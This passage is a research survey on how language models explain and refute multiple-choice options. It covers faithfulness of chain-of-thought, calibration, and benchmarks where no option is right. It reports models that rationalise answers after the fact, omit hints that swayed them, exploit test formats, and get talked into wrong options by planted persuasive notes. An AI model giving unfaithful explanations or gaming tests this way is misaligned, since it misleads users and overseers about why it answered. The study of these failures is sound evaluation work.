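*Evaluating the Rationale Understanding of Critical Reasoning in Logical Reading Comprehension* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2023) tests refutations with multiple-choice questions, which can be scored without a judge. The test is built from ReClor, a set of logic questions from admission tests. Online workers wrote a sentence for each option explaining why it was right or wrong. Other workers then tried to match each sentence to its option, and the researchers dropped the sentences that failed this check, a fifth of the total. The researchers used a language model to write a sub-question about each option, with the sentences for all the options as the possible answers. After checking that people could answer the sub-questions, they had 3,003 of them for 943 main questions.

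In one example, Trisha thinks today's families are failing and should return to traditional values, while Jerod thinks they are good enough. The main question asks what the two disagree about. The right option is whether the family is "adequate as it is", and one distractor is whether it is "no longer traditional". A sub-question asks why this distractor is wrong, and the right answer is that both speakers agree families are no longer traditional.

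The table gives accuracy in percent for three models that were first given five solved ReClor questions. Random guessing would score about 25% on each kind of question. The last column counts a main question as correct only if the model also answered all its sub-questions correctly.

| | Main questions | Why the right option is right | Why a distractor is wrong | Main question and all sub-questions |
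|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 70B | 80.3 | 90.0 | 49.4 | 17.7 |
| InstructGPT | 71.8 | 88.4 | 57.1 | 18.2 |
| Flan-UL2 | 58.5 | 88.0 | 57.6 | 16.9 |
| People | 91.5 | 93.0 | 78.9 | 52.9 |

The models came close to people in identifying why the right option was right, but were more than 20 points behind in identifying why the distractors were wrong. They did hardly better on the main questions they had answered correctly, where LLaMA 2 identified 50.5% of these reasons and InstructGPT 60.7%. Choosing the right option was therefore weak evidence that a model could identify what was wrong with the others.

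The sub-questions about distractors contain negations, which might have confused the models. To test this, Kawabata and Sugawara removed the sub-question text, so InstructGPT had to match an option directly to one of the four sentences. It succeeded for 89.7% of the right options and 31.5% of the distractors, so the wording wasn't the main problem. InstructGPT may have partly relied on picking the sentence that supports the right answer whichever option it was given, which would work for every right option and fail for every distractor.

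Refutations written by people didn't help the model answer either. InstructGPT's accuracy on the main questions rose from 72.2% to 91.4% when the prompt included the reason for the right option, but fell to 66.0% when it included the reasons against the distractors. Three valid refutations are logically enough to answer a question with four options, but the format probably made them hard to use, because the workers were told not to write that an option was correct or incorrect. For example, the statement that Trisha and Jerod both consider families no longer traditional could look like support for the distractor to a reader who doesn't know it is a refutation.

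Kawabata and Sugawara also compared 50 pairs of reasons. Each pair had one reason written by a person and one by InstructGPT, and they preferred the person's in 35 pairs. Balepur and colleagues cite later work in which raters preferred models' explanations to those of online workers. They also cite evidence that models' explanations mislead users when the explanations are wrong. Newer models may write better refutations, or they may only write more convincing ones.

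A short search found no repeat of the sub-questions with a model from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent test is *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), which covers 31 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. It uses separate prompts to ask for the right answer and for a list of all the wrong options. A consistent model should never list its own answer as wrong. Within a model family, larger models and reasoning models were more consistent. This is encouraging, but the models only had to name the wrong options, so they could pass without having a correct reason for rejecting any of them.

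### Questions whose options are all wrong

A model that can refute every distractor should reject all the options when the correct one is missing. Researchers can easily test this by removing the correct option.

*When All Options Are Wrong* (Góral and Wiśnios, 2024) used simple additions and general-knowledge questions with two wrong options each. The expanded version, *Wait, that's not an option* (Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues, 2025), has examples such as "What is 59 + 63?" with the options 117 and 123. The prompt includes an instruction to respond only with A or B. One condition adds a warning that the answer may not be listed, another adds no hint, and a third adds an order to choose exactly one option. A reply counts as a success if the model points out that neither option is right or gives the missing answer, 122. The control questions have one right option. These are the 2025 results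 for addition, in percent.

| Model | Control | Warned | No hint | Ordered to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | 94.5 | 100.0 | 42.5 | 91.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100.0 | 97.3 | 64.5 | 57.3 |
| o1-mini | 100.0 | 39.0 | 41.8 | 18.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100.0 | 99.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 100.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

GPT-4o can add 59 and 63, so it probably failed because it obeyed the instruction to respond only with a letter. When Góral and colleagues removed that instruction in a follow-up test, the success rate rose from 9% to 84% without a hint and from 0% to 95% with the order to choose. The results also vary a lot between the two versions of the study. Without a hint, Gemini 1.5 Pro rejected both options 14% of the time in the 2024 version and 64.5% in the 2025 version. Llama 3.1-70B's rate went from 13% to 60%.

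People also often choose an answer when none of the options is right. Góral and colleagues gave 50 volunteers 30 addition problems, three of which had no right option, and 14 people spotted none of the three. The other human figures are unreliable. The researchers report that 15 people missed exactly one of the three, which would limit the average number spotted to 1.86, but they give an average of 2.02.

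Step-by-step reasoning greatly improved the models' success, but the scoring may have exaggerated the effect. Replies were limited to 128 tokens, and in one example Llama 3.1-405B calculated 122, noted that it had to choose between A and B, and was cut off. Since giving the missing answer counts as a success, such a reply could be scored as rejecting both options even if the model was about to choose one. Claude 3 Haiku, which finished its reply, correctly calculated 122 and then wrote, "Therefore, the answer is B. 123".

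*Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) describes models that should have chosen "None of the above" or "Something else" but kept recalculating to reach one of the listed numbers. This happened in about 29% of Gemma's multiple-choice outputs and 14% of Llama's. Asking a model to explain every option won't help if it treats a mismatch between its result and the options as a sign that its calculation is wrong.

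### Does asking for systematic analysis help?

Ling, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Boundary*, tested several prompts on a mix of questions with one, several or no right options. Their standard prompt, mentioned in the first section, raises questions about each option but requests only a number or "No correct answer". A "polished" version asks for a five-step analysis, including an assessment of the evidence for each option, but also requests only a short final answer. A third version shows the model its first answer and asks it to write a critical reflection before answering again.

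The first percentage in each cell below is how often a model rejected all the options when none was right, and the second is how often it chose the right option when there was one.

| Model | Standard prompt | Five-step analysis | Written reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.7 / 89.3 | 19.3 / 89.3 | 40.0 / 16.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 18.2 / 84.9 | 7.3 / 18.7 | 45.3 / 60.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 12.0 / 62.0 | 5.3 / 58.7 | 60.0 / 40.7 |
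| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.3 / 12.7 | 5.3 / 1.3 | 24.7 / 16.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.7 / 55.3 | 5.3 / 13.3 | 8.7 / 36.0 |

Asking for systematic analysis made four of the five models worse at noticing that no option was right. Written reflection made all five better at it, but four of them then did worse on questions that had a right option. GPT-4o's accuracy on those questions fell by more than 70 points. Similarly, on SATA-Bench, models that went through the options one by one rejected too many correct ones.

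Some of these figures probably reflect formatting or scoring problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the right option on only 12.7% of the questions with the standard prompt, but on 88.7% with a short prompt that gave no guidance, so it can't have lacked the knowledge. The standard prompt invites several answers at once, and Ling and colleagues' keyword search couldn't classify about a third of Claude's replies, which then went to a judge model.

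### Newer models and more tempting distractors

Newer models still often choose an option when none is right. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) removes the right option and tells the model that it may choose none. The eleven models in the study answered between 12% and 97.5% of the questions anyway. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best on every benchmark, but it answered 17% of the unanswerable questions on a reading test and 54% of those among medical questions with images.

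Models reject distractors much less reliably when the distractors are plausible. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tests a model called Jev and several others on lists where "none of the above" is the only right choice. The models chose it on 93 to 100% of the lists of random options. When the lists used the question's own distractors, they chose it on 79 to 88% for HotpotQA and only 7 to 37% for cases from the European Court of Human Rights. A test with absurd options would therefore make models look much better at refutation than they are.

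Models can also reject correct options. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025), "none of the above" was right for 25% of the questions, but reasoning models chose it 55.8% of the time and other models 30.1%. Even if the reasoning models chose it every time it was right, they must have rejected the right option in about 41% of the questions that had one. In their chains of thought, they often treated the question as a trick. A model that does this would score well on a test where every option is wrong, even if none of its reasons for rejecting them were valid.

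### How to grade a refutation

Tests in which every option is wrong therefore need to include ordinary questions too. They also need to account for gaps in a model's knowledge, because a model that doesn't know the subject can't be expected to notice that the right option is missing. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) does this by separately analyzing the questions that a model answered correctly when the right option was included.

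Even then, rejecting every distractor is weak evidence that the model's reasons are correct. A model that calculates 122 can reject 117 and 123 without finding the mistake behind either number. To grade the reasons, a test needs explanations from experts who understand why each distractor is tempting. The MIR physician's remark about sudden clubbing is a good example because it doesn't contradict the true fact about fibrosis.

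Kawabata and Sugawara gave their workers two useful criteria. A reason must be specific, meaning that it supports the verdict on one option and wouldn't fit the others. It must also be necessary, meaning that the verdict would change if the reason were false. In the melting ice question, "The glass is full to the brim" is true but isn't a specific reason to reject the option that the level falls. "The meltwater fills the space the ice took up below the surface" correctly rules out both a fall and a rise, so a grader who insisted on full specificity would reject a good reason. Specificity is most useful for catching empty reasons such as "This doesn't match the facts".

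Experts should also grade a sample of the reasons without seeing the judge's labels. The sample should include many negatively worded questions, and it has to include reasons that the judge accepted, or the errors it missed will stay hidden. Gemma's 13% is based on only 67 correct answers, so its 95% interval runs from 7 to 24%. Halving the interval's width would take about four times as many correct answers.

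Finally, the refutations should be scored separately. *Check The Scoreboard* borrows a scheme from education that gives credit for the share of distractors eliminated, but none if the model eliminates the right option. A model that rules out "fall" and "rise and then fall" in the ice question, but can't decide between the other two, gets two thirds of a point. This rewards partial knowledge that ordinary accuracy would miss, but it scores only which options the model eliminates, not why. If a model eliminates all three distractors but gives one wrong reason, such as rejecting "fall" by claiming that ice doesn't shrink when it melts, it still gets full marks, whereas a separate score for reasons would give it two out of three.

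## Do the explanations decide the answer or justify it afterwards?

A model can give a valid refutation that had nothing to do with its choice. Suppose it answers the melting ice question correctly and writes, "The level can't rise, because the meltwater exactly fills the space the ice took up." Any one of three claims about this sentence can be wrong while the others are right: that it is true, that writing it influenced the answer, and that it reports what influenced the answer.

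If the model met the puzzle many times in training, it may have recalled "stay the same" at once, in which case the physics in its explanation is correct but didn't influence the answer. A false statement can influence the answer, for example if the claim that shrinking ice lowers the level leads the model to choose B. A statement that has some influence can still leave out the main cause. If the prompt mentions that a professor favours C, the model may write only about displaced water, although it would have chosen A without that mention. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer, so this one is unfaithful because it omits the professor's opinion.

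### Reasons before and after the answer

An explanation written after the answer can't have produced it, though it can still accurately describe how the model chose. Putting the explanations first lets them influence the answer but doesn't guarantee that they will. If a reasoning model's reply goes through options A to D and ends with "C", the model may have chosen C in its chain of thought, which users often can't see, before it began the reply.

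A model may also settle on its answer early in its chain of reasoning. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B with probes, simple classifiers that predict the final answer from a model's internal activity. On easy MMLU questions, the probes predicted the answer far earlier than a second model that only read the text. Stopping the chain once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU, with similar accuracy. On the harder questions of GPQA Diamond, it saved up to 30%, and more of the reasoning seemed to matter. The models changed course in their written reasoning almost only in replies where the probe also showed a large shift, so these changes were usually genuine.

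*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that a model's early prediction has a causal role in its final answer, rather than being just a first guess that the model would still revise. A probe could read the final answer before the chain of thought began, and pushing the model's activity in the direction the probe had found changed the answer far more than an equally large push in an unrelated direction. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on decisions about whether to use an outside tool. Their pushes reversed between 7% and 79% of the decisions, depending on the model and test, and the model often justified the new decision in its chain of thought instead of resisting it.

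A model's reasoning can also stay much the same when its answer changes. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), pairs of replies with opposite answers to the same question were 96% as similar in their reasoning as pairs with the same answer. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning changed by a statistically significant amount. If most of the reasoning fits either answer, it can't fully explain why the model chose one of them.

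### Answering without the question

The options alone can reveal a lot about the answer. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (October 2025), Balepur, Desai and Rudinger hid the question and showed models only the options. They tested 12 models, with and without reasoning, on 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, and prompted them to use any strategy necessary. Some of the accuracies without the question are shown below. Blind guessing would score about 25%.

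| Model | ARC, no reasoning | ARC, reasoning | MMLU, no reasoning | MMLU, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 49.1% | 51.8% | 45.7% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.4% | 52.9% | 42.6% | 49.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.1% | 53.5% | 46.5% | 45.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 43.3% | 44.4% | 39.7% | 38.9% |
| Command R | 45.3% | 44.4% | 38.8% | 40.4% |

Without the question, the highest accuracy was GPT-5's 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and test when the models couldn't see the question, and in 25 when they could. GPT-5 Mini wrote much longer chains of reasoning at higher effort settings, but its accuracy without the question rose only slightly.

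To find out how the models did this, Balepur and colleagues read 180 chains of thought about ARC options from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-235B. The models recalled facts, looked for patterns among the options, eliminated options that were false in themselves and guessed the missing question. For example, one model rejected an option about food chains because spiders eat insects, not grass. Given the options oil, coal, trees and aluminium, a model guessed that the question asked for a renewable resource and chose trees.

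Some chains relied on shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. These chains were less likely to end in the right answer, and on ARC their odds of success were about half those of other chains. Eliminating options had no clear effect on success. Guessing the question seems to have mattered more. When models tried this, their guess matched the real question in 83% of correct answers on ARC and 77% on MMLU, compared with 9% and 13% of wrong answers.

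Balepur and colleagues therefore argue that answering correctly without seeing the question isn't always a shallow trick. A student with partial knowledge also rules out false statements and works out what the examiner probably wants, which takes some of the knowledge the test is meant to measure. The argument is convincing for the food chain, where the rejected statement is false whatever the question was. It is weaker for the renewable resource, because a model can guess a common exam question without being able to answer an unusual one about the same options. The researchers also can't rule out that the models had seen some of the questions in training.

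They also give an example of a bad strategy. The question, which was hidden from the model, asked which object could best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine, explaining that the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, it chose the bottle as the odd one out. "A refrigerator is a kitchen item" is true and may be the model's actual reason for rejecting the refrigerator, but it doesn't show that the refrigerator is the wrong answer to the question.

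A model could therefore write a plausible paragraph about every option without using the question. When the same three models were given the question, they still eliminated options and recalled facts, but they mostly used shallow cues to check an answer they had already found. One model wrote that some of the speeds offered for a turtle were too fast.

All this assumes that the chains show how the models chose. Balepur and colleagues ran three checks, which they say give only "soft evidence". First, most models gave the same answer with and without reasoning far more often than chance. This shows that the reasoning isn't about an unrelated decision, but the result would be the same if the model had already decided and the text made no difference. Second, GPT-5 could tell from a chain which option the model had picked, with over 90% accuracy, but it could do so just as easily if the chain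 were an invented justification. The third check is more informative. The researchers altered the options of 42 questions, for example by listing the right answer twice or replacing an option with "banana", and in every case the model either changed its answer or mentioned the alteration. The chains might still omit subtler influences.

### Explanations that give the answer away

Predicting an answer from its explanation is easy when the explanation names the answer. Sun and colleagues tested this by showing people the options and an explanation from one of the two CommonsenseQA collections, without the question. The participants picked the right option 78% of the time with ECQA, which discusses every option, and 43% with CoS-E. Explanations generated by T5, a small Google model trained on the same collections, gave away the answer less often. Raters judged that 64% of its ECQA-style explanations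 did so, compared with 89% of the human-written ones.

A model can use an explanation to find the answer without following its argument. Sun and colleagues trained T5 to answer questions, with explanations attached to 5% of the training examples. It answered 93.9% of test questions correctly when given the human ECQA explanation for each, but only 76.7% when the sentences of those explanations were shuffled. The model had learned that the explanations discuss the right option first. Training on shuffled explanations removed this dependence on order, and accuracy was about 86% on both versions, but the explanations could still give away the answer in other ways.

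An option-by-option explanation also reveals the answer through its verdict on each option. If it rejects A, B and D, the answer must be C, even if all three reasons are nonsense. Testing whether the reasons matter therefore requires separating them from the verdicts.

### How much can a written argument change?

A persuasive argument can change an answer that a model otherwise almost always gets right. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, October 2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B on 300 MMLU-Pro questions that had been cut down to four options. The model had answered all of them correctly in each of seven trial runs. Ni then added a note to the prompt naming the wrong option that was most tempting to the model. Some notes also included an argument for that option, written by Claude Opus 5.5 to be as persuasive as possible. Qwen wrote two to four sentences of reasoning before answering. It was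 wrong about 1% of the time without a note, and the table shows its error rate with a note.

| Note | Before the question | After the options |
|---|---|---|
| Names a wrong option | about 14% | 21.7% |
| Names it and argues for it | 67.2% | 40.4% |

Nearly all these wrong answers were the option the note had recommended. Part of the effect came from deference rather than the argument. Attributing the note to a professor or the session's organiser, instead of another participant, added about 25 points when the note included an argument. Using an assertive tone instead of a hesitant one added about 27 points.

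BiasPrompting also shows the model arguments for wrong options, but it includes one for the right option as well, and no authority endorses any of them, so the false arguments would probably do less harm. Ni didn't test competing arguments. Other models may also be much harder to sway. In a study Ni cites, a note from a "verified source" overturned 45% of this model's correct answers but under 1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

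Ni also tested what happens when the model has already written an explanation, using 100 questions that the model answered correctly only some of the time. The prompt either included or left out the model's first reasoning and answer, and then another participant recommended an option.

| What happened after the advice | First reasoning not shown | First reasoning shown |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer lost, wrong advice | 27.6% | 1.9% |
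| Right answer lost, wrong advice with an argument | 40.2% | 20.5% |
| Wrong answer corrected, right advice | 80.2% | 23.3% |
| Wrong answer corrected, right advice with an explanation | 95.0% | 71.4% |

The earlier reasoning made the model more likely to keep its answer, whether right or wrong. The effect on right answers was about as strong when Ni presented the reasoning as another participant's work, so it doesn't seem to have depended on the model treating the reasoning as its own. An explanation written after one answer can therefore still influence the next. If a model answers wrongly and a user asks it to explain all four options, the explanation may make the model less likely to accept the right answer when the user then suggests it.

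### Most written errors go nowhere

A whole argument can change an answer, but most single steps in a long chain of thought seem to matter much less. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, June 2026) mapped how steps build on one another in 1,260 chains of thought from five models, covering competition mathematics, GPQA Diamond science questions and debating topics. Other language models split each chain into steps and marked which earlier steps each one relied on. Another model judged whether the steps in the mathematics and science chains were correct.

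In the three reasoning models, 79.6% of the erroneous steps did not contribute to a final answer. Another 6.0% contributed to a correct answer, and 14.4% led to a wrong one. Many errors had no effect on the answer because the model abandoned that line of reasoning or corrected itself. In one chemistry problem, a model gave part of a molecule a mass of 31, then checked this and changed it to 45. Such corrections within a line of reasoning occurred about 19 times per chain. The corrected steps were right 84% of the time, compared with 64% for the originals.

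These results are compatible with Ni's. Ni uses a complete argument aimed at one tempting option to show that text can change an answer. Lee and colleagues examine whether each mistake in a chain of possibly hundreds of steps contributed to the answer. A model could make an error about option D, drop that option for another reason and choose C from a sound calculation. It could also choose C because of one persuasive paragraph and ignore everything else it wrote.

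"Fed into" here also means only that the text of a later step appears to build on an earlier one. A step could influence the model without the later text showing it. Lee and colleagues compared their map for one model with a more direct measure, which hides a step from the model and records how much the later text changes. The direct measure was hardly better at predicting the links on their map than assuming that each step depends on the ones just before it. So the 79.6% describes how steps connect in the written argument, and the share of errors with no influence on the answer could be quite different.

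A model can also write a false statement without making a mistake. Lee and colleagues found 161 passages in which a model assumed something in order to refute it, and 2,514 in which it worked through possible cases. Good option-by-option analysis requires assumptions such as "Suppose the level rises", so a checker that marks that sentence as an error would be wrong.

### Can a model argue sincerely for a wrong option?

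When a model argues for every option, its argument for a wrong one may be sincere, if the steps lead to the answer, or forced, if the answer is just added at the end without following from them.

In November 2026, Ikram, Huang and colleagues, in *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, had Claude Sonnet 4 write reasoning that would lead a 12-year-old to a particular wrong answer on a mathematics problem. In one problem, Julia buys a package of spoons, receives 5 more, uses 3 and has 12 left. The right answer is 10, but the student answered 4. Claude's text sets up the equation correctly, finds 10 and then subtracts 6 for no good reason. The researchers call this pattern "correct-then-fudge".

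A judge model gave 67.3% of the 26,584 arguments the highest score for realism and 23.8% the lowest. The lowest scores went mainly to arguments that forced the answer in this way or contained broken arithmetic. But a realistic argument doesn't necessarily lead to the intended answer. When the researchers removed the last line and had a small model continue the reasoning, the model reached the intended wrong answer only 42.9% of the time. Some of those failures were probably due to the small model's limitations, since its rate was only 70.2% on the student reasoning in the original dataset.

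Stronger models had more trouble following a wrong argument to its conclusion. The table shows how four models handled the dataset's student reasoning when told not to correct any mistakes.

| Model | Gave the correct answer | Reached the student's wrong answer | Gave another answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, trained for this task | 4.6% | 70.2% | 25.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 20.3% | 50.6% | 29.1% |
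| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 34.4% | 40.0% | 25.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.4% | 21.6% | 8.0% |

The problems weren't multiple-choice, and the prompt for writing the arguments included the correct answer, which may have encouraged the fudging. BiasPrompting doesn't reveal the answer, but a capable model can often work it out. When arguing for "rise", the model might then write that the meltwater fills the space left by the ice, but that the level rises anyway. The final prompt would then contain two explanations of why the level stays the same. Arguing for every option might therefore help because the arguments for wrong options reveal the right answer, rather than because the model considered each option fairly. Nobody appears to have tested this.

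Sincere arguments for wrong options are probably easier to write when the answer depends on judgement, such as which of two plausible diagnoses fits better, than when it depends on arithmetic, where there is little to support a wrong answer.

### Swapping, corrupting and deleting reasons

The most direct way to test whether an explanation affects the answer is to change the explanation and see whether the answer changes. When a model explains each option separately, a researcher could edit those explanations in three ways before the model gives its final answer.

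| Edit | Melting ice example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the reasons for two options | Put the reason against "rise" under "rise and then fall", and the other way round | Whether the model checks that a reason fits its option |
| Corrupt one refutation | Under "rise", write that the meltwater takes up more room than the ice had displaced | Whether the content of the reason counts |
| Delete one refutation | Remove the paragraph about "rise" | Whether the answer depends on having that reason |

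A short search found no study that made these edits to the reason for a single option. The closest is *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026), which inserted a whole line of reasoning for one wrong answer at the start of the model's own chain of thought and let the model continue from there. It tested 12 open reasoning models on 7,186 problems, many of them multiple-choice or true-or-false.

Han and colleagues count a model as faithful on a problem if its text never switches answers without giving a reason and the planted reasoning changes either its further reasoning or its answer. By this standard, 49.7% of the cases were unfaithful, usually because the model switched answers without giving a reason after the planted text. For example, a model might continue an argument for B and then answer A without mentioning the change.

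On average, the models were faithful on 70% of the legal problems but only 28% of the mathematics problems, where they often corrected the planted error without saying so. Accuracy hardly predicted faithfulness. Training affected faithfulness more than model size did. Adding reinforcement learning, which mostly rewards correct final answers, lowered the faithfulness rate from 60% to 46% for one small model and from 61% to 51% for another.

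The 49.7% isn't the share of explanations that misrepresent the model's reasoning, because under the formula a model also fails if it openly points out the planted error and returns to its original answer. Han and colleagues report that fewer failures came from the planted text having no effect than from inconsistency. Their test can't show which paragraph of a long argument mattered, and it works poorly on commercial models, whose hidden reasoning outsiders generally can't edit.

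Even a successful edit can be misleading if it changes the stated answer along with the reason. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave models school mathematics problems with complete solutions, most of which ended with a line like "The answer is 24". Corrupting the last third of the solution lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by 76 points. When Garcia removed just the answer line beforehand, the same corruption lowered accuracy by 4 points. The model had mostly been copying the stated answer, so the first result was weak evidence about whether it used the reasoning.

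Garcia also left the reasoning correct and made only the answer line wrong. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong line 63% to 100% of the time, compared with 30% for the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 and 1% for Qwen2.5-32B. Larger models may therefore be less prone to this problem, although the experiment covered only open models of up to 32 billion parameters.

An option-by-option explanation contains many verdicts, since each paragraph may end with "so A is wrong". A fair test would remove these verdicts, or keep them fixed while changing only the reasons. It would also need a comparison with harmless edits, because any change to the text can have an effect. In Ni's experiment, adding a paragraph about soup, tomatoes and other everyday matters lowered the error rate by 4 to 7 points. The test would also need repeated runs without edits, because reasoned answers sometimes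 change even when the prompt stays the same.

Garcia recommends checking how often the model answers correctly from the question alone. If it does so 95% of the time, editing the explanation can't reveal much. Questions on which the model is split between two options are more useful, and the edit should target the argument against the less likely one.

Another problem is that the explanations can repeat each other. In the ice example, the same fact about the meltwater can appear under "rise", "fall" and "stay the same". Deleting it from one paragraph leaves it in the other two, and swapping the reasons for "rise" and "fall" might change nothing. If the answer stays the same after one deletion, the deleted reason may still have mattered, because another reason could have been enough to produce the same answer. A researcher could delete the reasons one at a time and then in combination. If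 the answer never changes, the written reasons were probably unnecessary.

Which option the model switches to also matters. If corrupting the refutation of "rise" makes the model choose "rise" more often, the refutation probably helped decide the answer. If the answers scatter over all the other options, the edit may just have confused the model.

### Training models to give faithful explanations

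Asking for a more complete explanation doesn't necessarily produce a more faithful one. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tried to improve faithfulness through training. They gave a model two-option questions with an added hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours one answer. A second model read the chain of thought and predicted what the first would have answered without the hint. The chain counted as faithful if the prediction was right. Otherwise, the first model rewrote its chain to state the hint's influence, and the researchers trained the model on the new version.

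The main score combines how often the second model detects that a hint changed the answer with how often it avoids a false alarm when the hint didn't. On MMLU, training raised gpt-oss-120b's score by about 35 points. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the detection rate rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The trained model still followed many hints, but it mentioned them. For example, when a user had said that eating a husband's doughnut was no big deal, the model explained why the act seemed wrong and then said it would adjust its answer to the user's view.

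Hase and Potts also tried prompting Qwen3-235B for an exhaustive account of its reasoning, which is similar to asking for a reason for every option. Their best prompt described the test and told the model to write a chain of thought that would pass it, but training scored 25 points higher.

The training worked much less well for hints *against* an option, such as a fake code comment marking it as incorrect. Qwen3-235B's score rose only from 53% to 57% for these hints, compared with 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an option. The negative hints changed 18% of the model's answers and the positive ones 22%, so the difference isn't simply because the model ignored the negative hints. Hase and Potts suspect that negation is the problem. If so, a refutation may be an especially unreliable guide to why a model rejected an option.

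Training also produced only small gains when the researchers replaced the hints with related questions, such as asking for the least likely outcome instead of the most likely one. It raised the accuracy of the second model's predictions by about 2 points. A model learns to mention a professor's opinion much more easily than it learns to give reasons that reliably predict what it will do next.

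## Do reasons for every option show when an answer is wrong?

An explanation that doesn't reflect how a model chose its answer can still help show that the answer may be wrong. If the case for a rejected option looks as strong as the case for the chosen one, the model or its reader has reason to doubt the answer. To test this on models, researchers ask for a confidence score and check whether wrong answers get lower scores. With people, they check whether readers reject more of the wrong answers.

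### Grading a confidence score

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that it is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. The evaluator groups answers with similar confidence, often in steps of ten percentage points, and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. ECE is the average of these gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

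ECE = sum over groups of (group's share of all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly picked right answer has a higher score than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give an AUROC of about 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

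Suppose a model answers ten questions, five with 90% confidence and five with 60%. It gets four of the first five right and two of the second five. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 and 20 points, so ECE is their average, 15 points, or 0.15. Pairing each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs and ties in 10. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 71%.

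A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If the model gave all ten answers 60% confidence, its ECE would be zero, but its AUROC would be 50%, because the scores would not distinguish wrong answers from right ones. If it gave every right answer 99% and every wrong one 98%, its AUROC would be perfect, but it would still be badly overconfident. AUROC matters more for catching errors, since a user can choose the cutoff that works best. Neither measures accuracy, and a good confidence score can flag a wrong answer but not correct it.

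### Can reasoning make a model too confident?

Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, compared direct answers with ordinary chain of thought for seven models on MMLU, using the probability of the chosen letter as the confidence score. Reasoning made all seven more confident, and their confidence rose more on wrong answers than on right ones. Llama-3.1-8B's expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.11 to 0.28. GPT-4o's fell from 0.13 to 0.11, probably because it got more questions right. On the questions where GPT-4o gave the same answer with and without reasoning, its ECE rose from 0.07 to 0.09.

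One of their printed examples happens to discuss every option. The question asks which of four signs is *not* a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. The model calls all four symptoms, including bradycardia (a slow heartbeat), then correctly answers "bradycardia". It is about ten points more confident in this answer than when it answers without reasoning, even though the reasoning contradicts the answer.

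*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) describes an extreme case in models that accept images. The researchers had a model reason and answer, then do the same again with its earlier replies still in the conversation. After one round, its confidence was close to 100%, but its accuracy had not improved.

Reasoning models may be less prone to inflated confidence. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six of them with similar models that don't reason by default, and the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. The researchers attribute this to behaviours such as exploring alternatives and backtracking. Other models also became better calibrated when examples in the prompt led them to reason this way. This gives some support to the idea that considering alternatives can restrain confidence, while reasoning towards a single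 answer inflates it.

### Justifying every option before scoring the answer

In *Think Twice Before Trusting*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to every option. Their method has the model argue for each option, much as BiasPrompting does, but uses the arguments to score an answer the model has already given.

The model first answers the question directly, then justifies each option in a separate prompt. A final prompt contains the question, all the options and their justifications, labelled "possible explanations", and asks for the model's best guesses with a probability for each. The probability the model gives its original answer becomes that answer's confidence score. The order of the justifications affects the probabilities, so the researchers run the final prompt twice, once in each order, and average the results. Scoring an answer to a five-option question therefore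 takes seven prompts.

The table shows AUROC for GPT-3.5 on 300 questions from each of four tests. In two of them, SNLI and HANS, the model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

| Source of the confidence score | CommonsenseQA | PIQA | SNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities requested directly | 69.4 | 76.8 | 63.6 | 53.3 |
| Agreement among 30 ordinary chains | 81.8 | 76.7 | 66.7 | 59.4 |
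| Justifications for every option | 83.5 | 83.4 | 77.9 | 69.9 |
| Ordinary chains in place of the justifications | 78.7 | 81.3 | 67.1 | 53.7 |
| One justification per prompt, scores averaged | 80.3 | 84.0 | 68.5 | 54.1 |
| Justifications in one order only | 83.3 | 80.4 | 70.6 | 60.7 |

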